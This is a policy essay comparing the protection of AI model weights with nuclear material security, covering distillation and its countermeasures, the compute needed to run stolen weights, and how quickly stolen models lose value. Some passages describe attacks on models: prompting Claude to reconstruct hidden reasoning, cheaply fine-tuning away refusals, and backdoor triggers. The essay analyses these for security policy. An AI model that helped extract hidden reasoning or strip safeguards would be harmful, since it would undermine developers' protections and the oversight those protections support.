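A developer can check who its customers are. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because fraudulent accounts were easiest to open through these programmes. Honest students and small companies now have to prove more about themselves before they get access, but determined buyers go through resellers, who replace each banned account with another.

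Monitoring looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of variations on one prompt. Even an accurate detector will flag many honest accounts, because distillers are rare. Suppose 25,000 of a service's 100 million accounts belong to a distiller. A detector that found all of them and wrongly flagged only one honest account in a thousand would flag about 100,000 honest accounts, or four for every fraudulent one. Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. Many companies use a model through a cloud provider, and CNAS quotes Amazon's promise not to share its users' inputs and outputs with the model's developer. The developer may then see little or nothing of what a distiller does through that provider.

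Many American developers now hide the full chain of thought. This deprives distillers of the most useful training material, but it also removes a way for customers to check how the model reached its answer. Distillers can still train on the final answers, and they have tried to get models to reproduce the hidden reasoning. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step.

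The agencies also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful for training. Google says it has defences that can degrade a student model, and Anthropic is developing some that are meant not to affect legitimate customers. This defence may be the most unfair to customers who are wrongly suspected, because they may rely on slightly worse answers without knowing it, whereas customers who lose their accounts can at least complain.

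Companies could detect more distillation if they shared what they know, since a distiller can spread its requests over several services, but competition law makes some of them cautious about doing so. All these measures make distillation harder but do not end it, because an answer that is useful to an honest customer is also useful for training.

### The nearest nuclear parallels

People who reject the nuclear comparison because capability leaks through a model's outputs have a point. A competitor can use those outputs to train its own system to produce similar ones. By contrast, a power station that runs on plutonium fuel sends its customers electricity, which contains no plutonium, and a customer can't learn to enrich uranium by buying it already enriched.

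The contrast is less sharp for a country that buys a whole reactor, because every uranium-fuelled reactor makes some plutonium as it runs. India took the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Russia requires Iran to return the spent fuel from the power reactor Russia built at Bushehr, but an AI company can't take back the outputs its model has already given to users.

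Leaked know-how is a closer parallel to distillation, because the original owner loses no material. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, followed it closely. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya also received drawings of a bomb. States shared nuclear knowledge voluntarily too. In the 1950s, as part of its Atoms for Peace programme, the United States published methods for separating plutonium and trained foreign scientists, including many from India. Like a company selling access to a model, it offered something with peaceful uses that could also help a rival.

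Governments try to contain know-how through secrecy and export control. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it. American companies need permission to give some kinds of technical help to foreign nuclear programmes, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules cover technology as well as equipment. The equivalent law for AI is less developed. As of June 2026, American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, according to Osmonbekov (2026), although a House committee had approved a bill in April to authorise sanctions against companies that practise it.

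France enriches uranium in centrifuges of Urenco's design on a "black-box" basis, meaning that the French operator runs the machines without learning how to make them. This protects the design because enriched uranium reveals very little about the centrifuge. Offering a model through an interface while hiding its weights and reasoning is a similar arrangement, but it protects less because others can use the model's answers to help reproduce its capabilities.

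Secrecy is also less practical for AI. A weapons laboratory never has to explain its designs to the public, but an AI company makes money by selling access to its models' outputs. Someone who receives a bomb design still has to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which took Pakistan about a decade. Distilling a model requires chips, engineers and a reasonably good model to start from, all of which the companies named in the advisory already have.

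### What weight security still protects

A developer whose weight files were completely secure would still lose capability through its model's outputs for as long as it sold access to the model. Distillation may have been a more common form of attack than weight theft in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw frequent distillation attempts that year but no direct attacks on frontier models by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks, although it might well have missed a successful theft of weights.

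Weights are still worth protecting, because stealing them gives an attacker much more than distillation does. A thief gets the whole model at once, including abilities that no distiller thought to ask about, and can remove its refusals with a little further training. A distiller has to pay for training and gets an incomplete imitation. The distiller must also keep querying the model through its owner or a cloud company, either of which can examine the traffic and close the accounts.

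Outsiders can distil a model only from the answers it gives them. They cannot collect answers from a model that its developer uses solely for its own research, or pathogen designs from a public model that reliably refuses to help with them. Theft of the weights therefore remains the larger danger for models and abilities that the owner keeps from the public.

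## From theft to use: building a weapon versus running a model

Someone who steals fissile material still has to make a weapon out of it, which would be slow and difficult even for experts, while someone who steals a model's weights only has to get them running on suitable computers. The common claim that a thief can use stolen weights immediately is roughly true of one who already runs a large data centre, but less true of one who has to find the hardware first.

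### From stolen material to a weapon

A bomb-maker first needs enough material. In a Cato Institute chapter, the political scientist John Mueller, a sceptic about nuclear terrorism, puts the total amount of highly enriched uranium in all known thefts at less than 16 pounds (about 7 kg). That looks too low, because the uranium from Podolsk, Prague, Sukhumi and the naval shipyard alone comes to nearly 11 kg. But even 11 kg is less than half of the IAEA's significant quantity, and the thefts happened in different places.

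The material must also be in a suitable form. The IAEA publishes estimates of conversion time, which is how long it would take to turn various materials into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same elements in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| The same elements inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
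| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, or thorium | 3–12 months |

Inspectors use these times to decide how often to check a state's material, since a check after the conversion is too late. The estimates therefore assume a well-prepared state, which has already built the plants, tested the processes and finished every other part of the bomb. They leave out the time to move the material and assemble the weapon. A group starting from nothing would take much longer, and could not use the materials in the last row, because no terrorist group could enrich uranium or breed plutonium.

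Mueller describes a series of hurdles the group would then face. It would have to recruit scientists, machinists and managers with rare skills who could leave their normal lives without raising suspicion. It would also have to equip a workshop, keep everyone loyal, build the device and smuggle it to its target, and the device might still not work. Mueller thinks the project could take months, or a year or more, even in the best circumstances.

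### Could a terrorist group do it?

Mueller calls the likelihood that terrorists will get an atomic bomb "vanishingly small", a phrase the Belfer Center quotes in a reply to sceptics. The Cato Institute chapter cites two physicists at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, who concluded that building a bomb "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group". Stephen Younger, a former head of nuclear weapons research at Los Alamos, thought it far-fetched that an isolated group with poor tools and unreliable electricity could build one.

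On the other side, Bunn (2009), in *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism*, cites repeated government studies that found a technically sophisticated group might well manage a crude bomb if it had the fissile material. Bunn adds that producing this material took more than 90% of the Manhattan Project's effort. Bunn and Wier reached a similar conclusion in an earlier article, *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, but warned against exaggerating the danger. More recently, Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, think a modern weapon is probably out of reach for a non-state group but a crude device is possible. In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the National Academies expect that such a device would be unreliable, with an unpredictable yield, but could still kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people in a major city.

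Bunn and Mueller disagree partly because they ask different questions. Bunn asks what a capable group could do once it had the material, while Mueller asks how likely a group is to get through every step, including the theft. If there were ten steps and a group had an 80% chance of completing each, it would succeed only 11% of the time. But the steps are not independent, because a group competent enough to obtain 25 kg of uranium would probably do better than most at the later ones too. They also disagree about motive. Bunn reports that al-Qaeda repeatedly tried to buy nuclear material and carried out preliminary tests with conventional explosives. Mueller cites a recovered al-Qaeda computer that showed only $2,000 to $4,000 set aside for research on weapons of mass destruction, apparently none of it for nuclear work.

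Both sides nevertheless treat getting the material as the main obstacle, and neither thinks a group could get from theft to explosion quickly. The delay gives police and intelligence services time to act, and the thieves have to expose themselves during it. According to Mueller, none of the known thieves had a buyer lined up, and the police caught nearly all of them while they were trying to sell.

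The time it takes to build a weapon is most useful to defenders if somebody knows about the theft. Mueller expects a search to begin almost at once, but Bunn notes that in virtually all the known cases, nobody had noticed the material was missing before the authorities seized it. Bunn also thinks that material is about a thousand times harder to find once it has left the site. Still, the group has to stay undetected for months, and any recruit, supplier or neighbour might give it away.

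### Getting stolen weights to run

A thief of model weights needs the complete file, software that can run it and enough accelerators. If the model refuses some of the thief's requests, the thief also has to remove those refusals.

Suppose the model has 3 trillion weights stored at one byte each. The file is then 3,000 GB, which just fits in the memory of 15 accelerators with 200 GB each. In practice the thief needs more accelerators, because the same memory also has to hold the intermediate results the model computes for each conversation.

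A large open-weight model provides a check on this estimate, since anyone who downloads one is in much the same position as a successful thief, except that the downloader also gets instructions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored at four bits each, and the cloud company Hyperstack gives the file size as 1.56 TB. The table shows how many chips people have used to run the model.

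| NVIDIA chip | Chips for one copy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | 8 | vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) |
| B200 | 16 | vLLM |
| H200 | 16 | *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's account |
| H100 | 32 | Hyperstack |

Dividing the file size by a B200's memory gives only nine chips. The real number is higher because the software has to divide the model evenly, which rules out most group sizes, and because conversations also take up memory. The 3 TB model is about twice as large as Kimi K3, so it would probably need about 32 B200s instead of 15.

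That is a lot of hardware for an individual but not for a company, and a thief can rent it instead of buying it. Hyperstack's 32 chips cost $64 an hour, or about $47,000 a month, at the "spot" rate, which is discounted because the provider may take the machines back.

Starting the model is quick. NVIDIA's guide to running it, *Kimi-K3*, allows several hours for the download and tens of minutes for the first start. Hyperstack had the model answering requests 11 minutes after launch.

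Those times depend on software that others had already written. The developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, had started adding support for Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), the model's design is so unusual that most of the assumptions in such software "break somewhere". LMSYS had help from Moonshot and NVIDIA in adapting its own program. Even after the release, the user with 16 H200s found that vLLM's version had a memory bug on those chips and had to switch to LMSYS's program.

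A thief who stole a secret model with a new design would have no outside help in running it. This might not matter much if the thief had also taken the developer's code. Otherwise, engineers would have to work out the design from the weights, as RAND thinks an attacker might, and then write the software themselves. A strong team could probably do this, but it would take more than a few hours.

### Removing the refusals

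Further training can undo a model's refusals cheaply. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues used one GPU and less than $200 to remove most of the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. If the cost rose in proportion to size, doing the same to a model with 3 trillion weights would cost less than $10,000, though the thief would need enough chips to hold the model during training. LMSYS released software for training Kimi K3 on the same day as the software for running it.

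A developer can try to build a more durable safeguard by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) says this approach is promising but its effectiveness is still an open question. This filtering would be hard to apply to skills such as programming, which are useful for both honest work and attacks.

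### One copy versus mass use

Running one copy of a model is much easier than offering it to the public. NVIDIA tested Kimi K3 on AI agent tasks with a typical input of 64,000 tokens. Sixteen NVIDIA GB300 chips handled 24 to 36 agents at once, depending on the software, and each chip produced about 62 to 91 tokens a second across all the agents.

The table extends those results to larger uses. The last row is based on Brown and colleagues' example of 100 million daily users, each receiving ten pages (about 7,500 tokens) a day.

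| Use | GB300 chips needed |
|---|---|
| 24 to 36 agents at once | 16 |
| 1,000 agents at once | About 440–670 |
| 10,000 agents at once | About 4,400–6,700 |
| 100 million users a day | About 95,000–140,000 |

These figures are rough. Short conversations need less computing than long agent tasks, which makes the last row too high, but the row also assumes that demand is the same at every hour, which makes it too low. NVIDIA tuned the system to give each agent a fast response, so a thief who could tolerate slower answers would get more work from the same chips. Even so, a company that replaced a public service with a stolen model would need thousands of times as many chips as someone running a single copy.

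The age of the chips also matters. In NVIDIA's tests, 32 H200s handled only four agents, although part of the gap came from software that NVIDIA used on the GB300s but not on the H200s.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country's power will come to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Stealing a model gives a country the capability but not the chips. If the value of a frontier model lies mainly in replacing large numbers of workers or researchers, a thief with few chips gains little of it. But some uses need few chips. A few dozen agents could search important software for vulnerabilities, and a rival's engineers could learn a lot from studying one copy.

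### How soon different thieves could use a model

A large technology company or a government with its own data centres could have a stolen model running within hours if it also had the code to run it, or perhaps within weeks if it had to write that code itself. It could use chips from its existing services rather than wait for new hardware.

China is the country that American officials worry about most, and its chip supply is limited partly by its own choice. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission in April that the United States had loosened its controls on AI chips late the previous year. But a week before the hearing, the commerce secretary had told the Senate that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips. Lohn argues that Beijing is holding back because it wants to build up its domestic industry and will accept shortages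 in the meantime. Chinese companies have also smuggled in chips worth billions of dollars.

At an assumed price of $40,000 each, $1 billion buys 25,000 chips. By NVIDIA's figures, that many GB300s would run about 37,000 to 56,000 agents at once, while the same number of H200s would run about 3,000. Either number of agents would be plenty for espionage or cyberattacks, but far too few to serve a public the size of China's. A chip shortage therefore limits how widely China could use a stolen American model but does not prevent it from using one.

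A small criminal or terrorist group, by contrast, has no data centre, may have nobody who can write software for an unfamiliar model, and has to rent or steal computing power without attracting attention. It can use less powerful hardware if it compresses the weights further, which lowers the quality of the answers, or keeps most of them in ordinary computer memory, which makes the answers very slow. Such a group might need weeks to get a stolen model running, and some would fail.

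A running model is also only a means to an end. For a cyberattack, the thief may need little more than the model and an internet connection. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, which could take as long as the later stages of a nuclear plot.

The difference between fissile material and model weights in the time from theft to use depends partly on how prepared the thief is. The IAEA's shortest estimate, 7 to 10 days, applies to a state that has prepared everything in advance. Such a state could use stolen plutonium almost as quickly as an unprepared company could use stolen weights. But preparing to build a bomb takes years and is hard to explain if discovered, whereas preparing to run a large model means building a data centre, which many companies do openly for ordinary business.

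### Computing as the barrier after a theft

Stolen weights are easy to copy, so computing power is the only scarce thing the thief still needs. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips to fissile material. They propose "compute security", which means tracking the chips and stopping smugglers from supplying them to terrorist groups and hostile small states. Lohn favours more money for the agency that enforces American export controls, and thinks requiring chips to report their location is probably worthwhile, even though there may be ways around the requirement.

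These measures have to be in place before a theft. After discovering one, a developer could ask cloud companies to look for the stolen file and check new customers who have rented groups of powerful chips. That might stop a careless thief, but honest customers routinely order 32 chips. Confidential computing, which developers use to hide their weights from cloud companies, could also hide stolen weights from them. Plutonium is much easier to control in this respect because, unlike computing power, it isn't rented out commercially.

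Control of computing also weakens over time as models of a given capability become cheaper to run, and it does almost nothing against a state that uses its own machines. If such a state steals a model, responders should assume that it is already in use and try to limit the harm. For example, if the model is good at finding software vulnerabilities, the owner can use its own copy to look for the same flaws and warn the people who maintain the software. Lohn cautions that installing the fixes is harder than writing them. Some systems are difficult to shut down or restart, so installing the fixes everywhere can take a long time, and an attacker can study a published fix to learn how to break into machines that don't have it yet.

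## How long stolen weights keep their value

A thief may have a stolen model running within hours, but it will be among the best for only a few months, because its owner and rival developers keep releasing better and cheaper ones. Fissile material does not go out of date, so plutonium stolen today could still be used to make a bomb in 2050.

### How slowly fissile material ages

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so 8 kg of it loses less than 12 grams in half a century. The half-life of uranium-235 is about 704 million years, so the 2 kg of highly enriched uranium that disappeared from Sukhumi in the 1990s has since lost less than a tenth of a milligram of its uranium-235.

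Decay also damages the metal. When a plutonium nucleus decays, it throws out a helium nucleus and recoils, knocking nearby atoms out of place. This worries American officials because the United States made most of its pits, the plutonium cores of its warheads, before 1989. But estimates of how long a pit lasts have mostly risen. The Arms Control Association reports that the figure was 45 to 60 years until 2006, when new results raised it to at least 85. That year JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded that most types would last more than 100 years, according to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026). A 2012 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found no unexpected problems up to 150 years.

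*Plutonium Aging* (2026), a JASON study for Congress, returned to the question. Laboratories have seen some effects of ageing since 2010, but JASON found that these do not cast doubt on the weapons' present performance. The government released only a summary, which gives no new estimate of lifetime in years.

A thief could use plutonium for longer than these estimates suggest. JASON defines the end of a pit's life as the point when ageing has reduced a particular weapon's performance margin too much. A group that would settle for a crude bomb could use older metal or recast it.

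Other parts of a nuclear arsenal do wear out. Many modern warheads need tritium, which has a half-life of about 12 years, so a stolen warhead would gradually become less powerful. But spent fuel becomes easier to steal over time, because it slowly loses the radiation that makes it dangerous to approach. A government that wants to stop guarding its material has to get rid of it. Between 1993 and 2013, for example, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into fuel for American power stations.

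### How fast models improve and get cheaper

Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that this cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

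The price of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because developers can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. Both estimates concern test scores, and the cost of finishing long practical tasks may fall more slowly.

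The best models are also improving. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The first 24-point rise took 29 months, and the second took 15 months, or about 19 points a year.

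GPT-5 was a leading model when it was released, but six months later at least six models had higher scores in Epoch AI's data. By late May 2026, nine and a half months after its release, at least 17 did, including Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A thief gains little from a stolen model once an equally good one is free. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay by comparing each major open-weight release with the first public closed model that scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, then 64 days old, when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

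Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months on its index for the first part of 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the lag in cyberattack skills was 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. By October the open-weight GLM-5.3 had nearly matched them, scoring 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, against 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. Barry estimates the lag at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

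The lag between closed and open-weight models looks shortest on the day an open-weight model is released. The owner of a closed model cares more about how long it takes for a free model to match it, which was about eight months for GPT-5. The scores also have margins of error of several points, so none of these figures is exact to the month.

Test scores may also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI gave six models realistic tasks from its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks. But open-weight models are getting better and easier to run. The best ones that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A small group that lacked the chips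 to run a stolen frontier model could therefore run something about as good on a home computer a year later.

All of this depends on developers continuing to publish weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that closed models' lead over open ones has stayed at about six months for several years and will probably remain there. But if Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models, or governments banned the most dangerous ones, stolen weights would keep their value longer.

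### A model stolen today

Suppose that someone steals a model that scores 174, the current record, and that its owner charges $100 for a certain job. The table assumes that the best score keeps rising by 1.6 points a month, that open-weight models stay six months behind, and that the price of a given ability falls 13-fold a year.

| Time after the theft | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Price of the same job |
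|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 164 | $100 |
| 6 months | 184 | 174 | $28 |
| 12 months | 193 | 184 | $7.70 |
| 24 months | 212 | 203 | $0.59 |

The stolen model ranks first at the time of the theft. If it follows GPT-5's path, it will rank seventh or lower after six months and below seventeenth after a year. After two years, the best free model will be 29 points ahead of it, a wider gap than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If prices fall only fivefold a year, a job that costs $100 at the time of the theft will still cost $20 after one year and $4 after two.

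The thief's costs fall much more slowly, because the stolen model needs as much computing as before. If the thief can do the job on rented chips for $30, buying the same ability from a developer is already slightly cheaper after six months. Tabarrok (2026) similarly argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open-weight models seem less of a threat to leading developers once those developers' own falling prices are taken into account. A criminal whom developers would refuse to serve might keep using the stolen model, at least until an equally capable open-weight model came out.

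### Competitive advantage and danger

The competitive advantage from a theft disappears soonest. A company that steals a model gains only that model's advantage over the best one it could otherwise use. Since anyone can use the best open-weight model, stealing a newly released frontier model gives a lead of roughly three to seven months. Stealing an unreleased model gives a longer lead, because the time until its release is added.

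The danger from a model lasts longer, because a model that can help with an attack can still do so after better ones appear. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Anyone who keeps a copy can try the same on future fixes.

Stolen weights add less danger once an equally capable open-weight model exists. Until then, the thief may be the only person who can use the model's abilities without the owner's safeguards. Afterwards many people can, and recovering the stolen copy would make little difference. The open-weight model may also cost much less to use. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated an average cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later.

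AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and a theft takes that time away. A criminal who steals a model in its first week can start attacking software before anyone has fixed the flaws the model finds. The same theft six months later does less harm if defenders have used the time well. Preparing for an engineered pathogen takes longer because it may require new vaccines and stocks of protective equipment. A model that could help make such a pathogen may therefore remain dangerous for years.

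### Stolen weights as a starting point

A thief can also use stolen weights to build other models. The thief could train the stolen model further, or distil its full reasoning, which customers often can't see, into a smaller model. The thief could also use the stolen model to write code and run experiments. The results remain useful after the stolen model is obsolete.

According to Astral Codex Ten, leaked algorithms could let anyone run a frontier laboratory, while open weights are something people "can use but not improve upon". Most people who download a model probably can't improve it, but a company with thousands of chips and its own researchers could.

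A stolen model would matter far more if it could greatly speed up AI research. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of a rival and has just built a model that makes research four times as fast. Over the next six months the developer makes 24 months of ordinary progress and the rival makes six, so the lead grows from 6 months to 24. If the rival steals the model on the first day and has as many chips, it catches up at once and keeps pace instead of falling two years behind.

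If the rival steals the same file six months later, it gains nothing, because by then it has reached that level on its own. Faster research makes any one model obsolete sooner, but it also makes the short period before then more valuable.

The fourfold figure is only an illustration, and research also needs chips for experiments, which a thief can't get by copying a file. But researchers at METR, which tests AI models, reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). When Epoch AI tested models on its own work, they were good at coding and data analysis but fell short on open-ended work, such as designing informative experiments. Such models can already speed up parts of research, but a much larger gain probably requires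 them to choose good experiments as well.

### Do training secrets last longer?

Developers also have secret methods for training and running models, which RAND calls algorithmic insights. RAND cites an estimate that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. A single secret that made training three times as efficient would therefore be worth about a year of progress at that rate.

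According to RAND, how long a secret stays valuable depends on how soon a better method replaces it and how soon someone else discovers it. Some secrets give an advantage for only weeks, while others might give one for years. Stolen weights give the thief a finished model, but a good method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. Anyone who had stolen that technique before its publication in 2017 could have used it on successive generations of models.

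But outsiders can work out some methods from a finished product. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1, which Brundage says used a similar approach, matched it 130 days later by Raschka's measure. OpenAI's secret method gave it a lead about as long as the one a typical frontier model's weights give now.

The best training secrets probably stay valuable longer than any set of weights, but many do not. Training secrets are also useful to fewer thieves, because a group without chips, data and engineers has little use for a training method. RAND notes that such a group could still sell the method to someone who has them. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, so a thief may still learn from a model that is no longer worth running.

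Nuclear know-how tends to stay useful longer than stolen model weights. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and Iran was still using centrifuges descended from them some fifty years later. An older enrichment method can still produce material for a bomb, but a company that competes in AI needs methods about as good as its rivals'.

Brundage favours concentrating on weights and argues that secrets need computing power to be useful, and that most of that power goes into running weights. Brundage still thinks some secrets are worth protecting for a time. Concentrating on weights is more affordable because they lose their value quickly, so the strictest measures need not apply to each model forever.

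### The value of a year's delay

If guards delay a thief by a year, 8 kg of plutonium-239 loses about a quarter of a gram to decay. The delay helps only if the authorities use it to catch the thief or move the material somewhere safer. Delaying the theft of weights by a year achieves much more by itself. In the example above, a free model would be 10 points better by then, and the price of the same job would have fallen by more than 90%. Checks on outgoing data might add 200 days to a theft, and even that would be enough time for an equally capable open-weight model to appear.

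Defences that a determined state could eventually break may therefore still be good enough for weights. A system that would take such a state 18 months to break into is inadequate for a plutonium store, but could protect a public model for nearly all of its valuable life. The system has to work from the day training produces something worth stealing, though, because a theft does the most damage in the first few months.

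A plutonium store can use the same vault for decades, but an AI company must also keep extending its protection to new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 around the beginning of September and Fable 5.2 in November. At that pace, a company that guarded each model for a year would have about five in its most secure systems at once. It could keep the same buildings and many of the same rules, but new chips and software would bring new weaknesses, and engineers would have little time to find them before the next model arrived.

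Some weights stay sensitive much longer than others, so a fixed expiry date for protecting them would be a mistake. A model trained on military secrets may reveal them long after its general abilities have become ordinary. A model also stays sensitive, whatever its age, while it has a dangerous skill that no open-weight model has matched. An owner deciding when to relax protection should check what others can already do without the model and what its weights might still reveal.

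## States as the main feared thieves

Stolen weights are worth most to thieves who can use them quickly and on a large scale, mainly governments and the companies they support. Most plans for protecting weights therefore treat foreign intelligence services as the hardest attackers to stop. Nuclear security, by contrast, concentrates on terrorists, criminals and insiders. A nuclear site is expected to hold off an armed gang, but not a foreign army.

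### What a nuclear site must be able to defeat

Guards can't prepare for every attack, so the government gives the operator of a nuclear site a design basis threat, which describes the attackers the operator must be able to defeat. The IAEA's INFCIRC/225 advises each state to write its own, using what its police and intelligence services know. The operator designs fences, alarms and a guard force to defeat those attackers, and the state takes responsibility for stronger ones.

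Most of these documents are secret, but the NRC publishes an outline of the one for American plants that hold large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The attackers in it have military training and are willing to kill and to die. They may split into teams and arrive from several directions with automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles. An employee may give them information or open a door, or may steal the material without outside help. The outline also includes a cyberattack, but it leaves out the number of attackers, which only the government and the plants know.

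American reactor operators do not have to defend their plants against an enemy state. The regulator adopted this rule in 1967, after an objector argued that two reactors planned at Turkey Point in Florida should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. It decided that defending the country was the military's job. A power company can't maintain air defences, and a government that attacked a reactor openly would risk a war. A government that wants plutonium for an arsenal is also better off building its own reactor than raiding another country's.

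Nuclear history does not always fit this division of labour. In 1965, American officials found that a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for roughly 100 kg of highly enriched uranium. Some CIA officials later believed that the uranium had gone to Israel, but investigators never proved it, and the plant's founder denied it. In 2022, Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station. An ordinary design basis threat would not have required the station's operator to prevent such an attack.

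### RAND's classes of attacker

RAND's scale for model weights has no such upper limit. Each of its five security levels corresponds to a class of attack, defined by the people, time and money behind it.

| Class | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|
| 1 | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
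| 4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A thousand leading experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker the NRC assumes, an armed group with inside help, would fall roughly into class 3. Classes 4 and 5 are state operations, and a class 5 attacker may spend a thousand times as much as a class 3 attacker. Civil nuclear sites have no counterpart to security levels SL4 or SL5.

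RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights or gain the access a thief would need. They include exploiting unpatched software, bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. Experts scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for states. The experts agreed fairly well about weaker attackers and much less about states. Several said that victims never disclose the vast majority of top state operations, which may help explain the disagreement.

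States can also spread the cost of their tools over many targets. A flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find, but a government that already has one pays little to use it again. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and an FBI director's remark implying that China employs more than 175,000 hackers.

A government can reasonably ask an AI company to resist state attackers, even though it excuses a power company from fighting an army, because weights can be stolen remotely and silently. Their owner may not know who stole them, or that they were stolen, so the threat of retaliation deters a thief less than it deters an invader. Governments also tolerate a good deal of spying that stops short of force. An AI company therefore can't leave defense against states to the military as a power company can, although it may need help from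 its government's intelligence agencies. But RAND warns that companies will find their weights much harder to secure in countries where the intelligence services conduct operations against targets on their own soil.

### What states have stolen so far

Lohn told the congressional commission in April 2026 that China's motives for stealing American AI had been limited until recently but were growing. The best models now give an advantage in cyberattacks. Outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos at the time, so China would have had to steal it to learn what it could do. The companies also hold details of thousands of unfixed software flaws that their models have found, so a spy might break in for those rather than for the weights.

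Theft is less attractive for other reasons too. Lohn thinks Chinese developers are mainly competing to get cheap, adequate models into wide use, while American developers are racing to build the most capable model at any cost. Beijing also has reason to distrust American models, because a developer can train one to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. And stealing a model might save China only a modest amount of time. In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The same article quotes Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, who thinks China may have very good models it has not shown anyone.

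Chinese hackers have a long record of stealing other things. Lohn traces it from attacks on American defence contractors more than twenty years ago to Operation Aurora, which took intellectual property from large technology companies in 2009. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of AI trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with two Chinese companies. The files would help someone build a supercomputer for training models, but they did not contain a frontier model.

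Other breaches are harder to attribute. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. OpenAI reportedly believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

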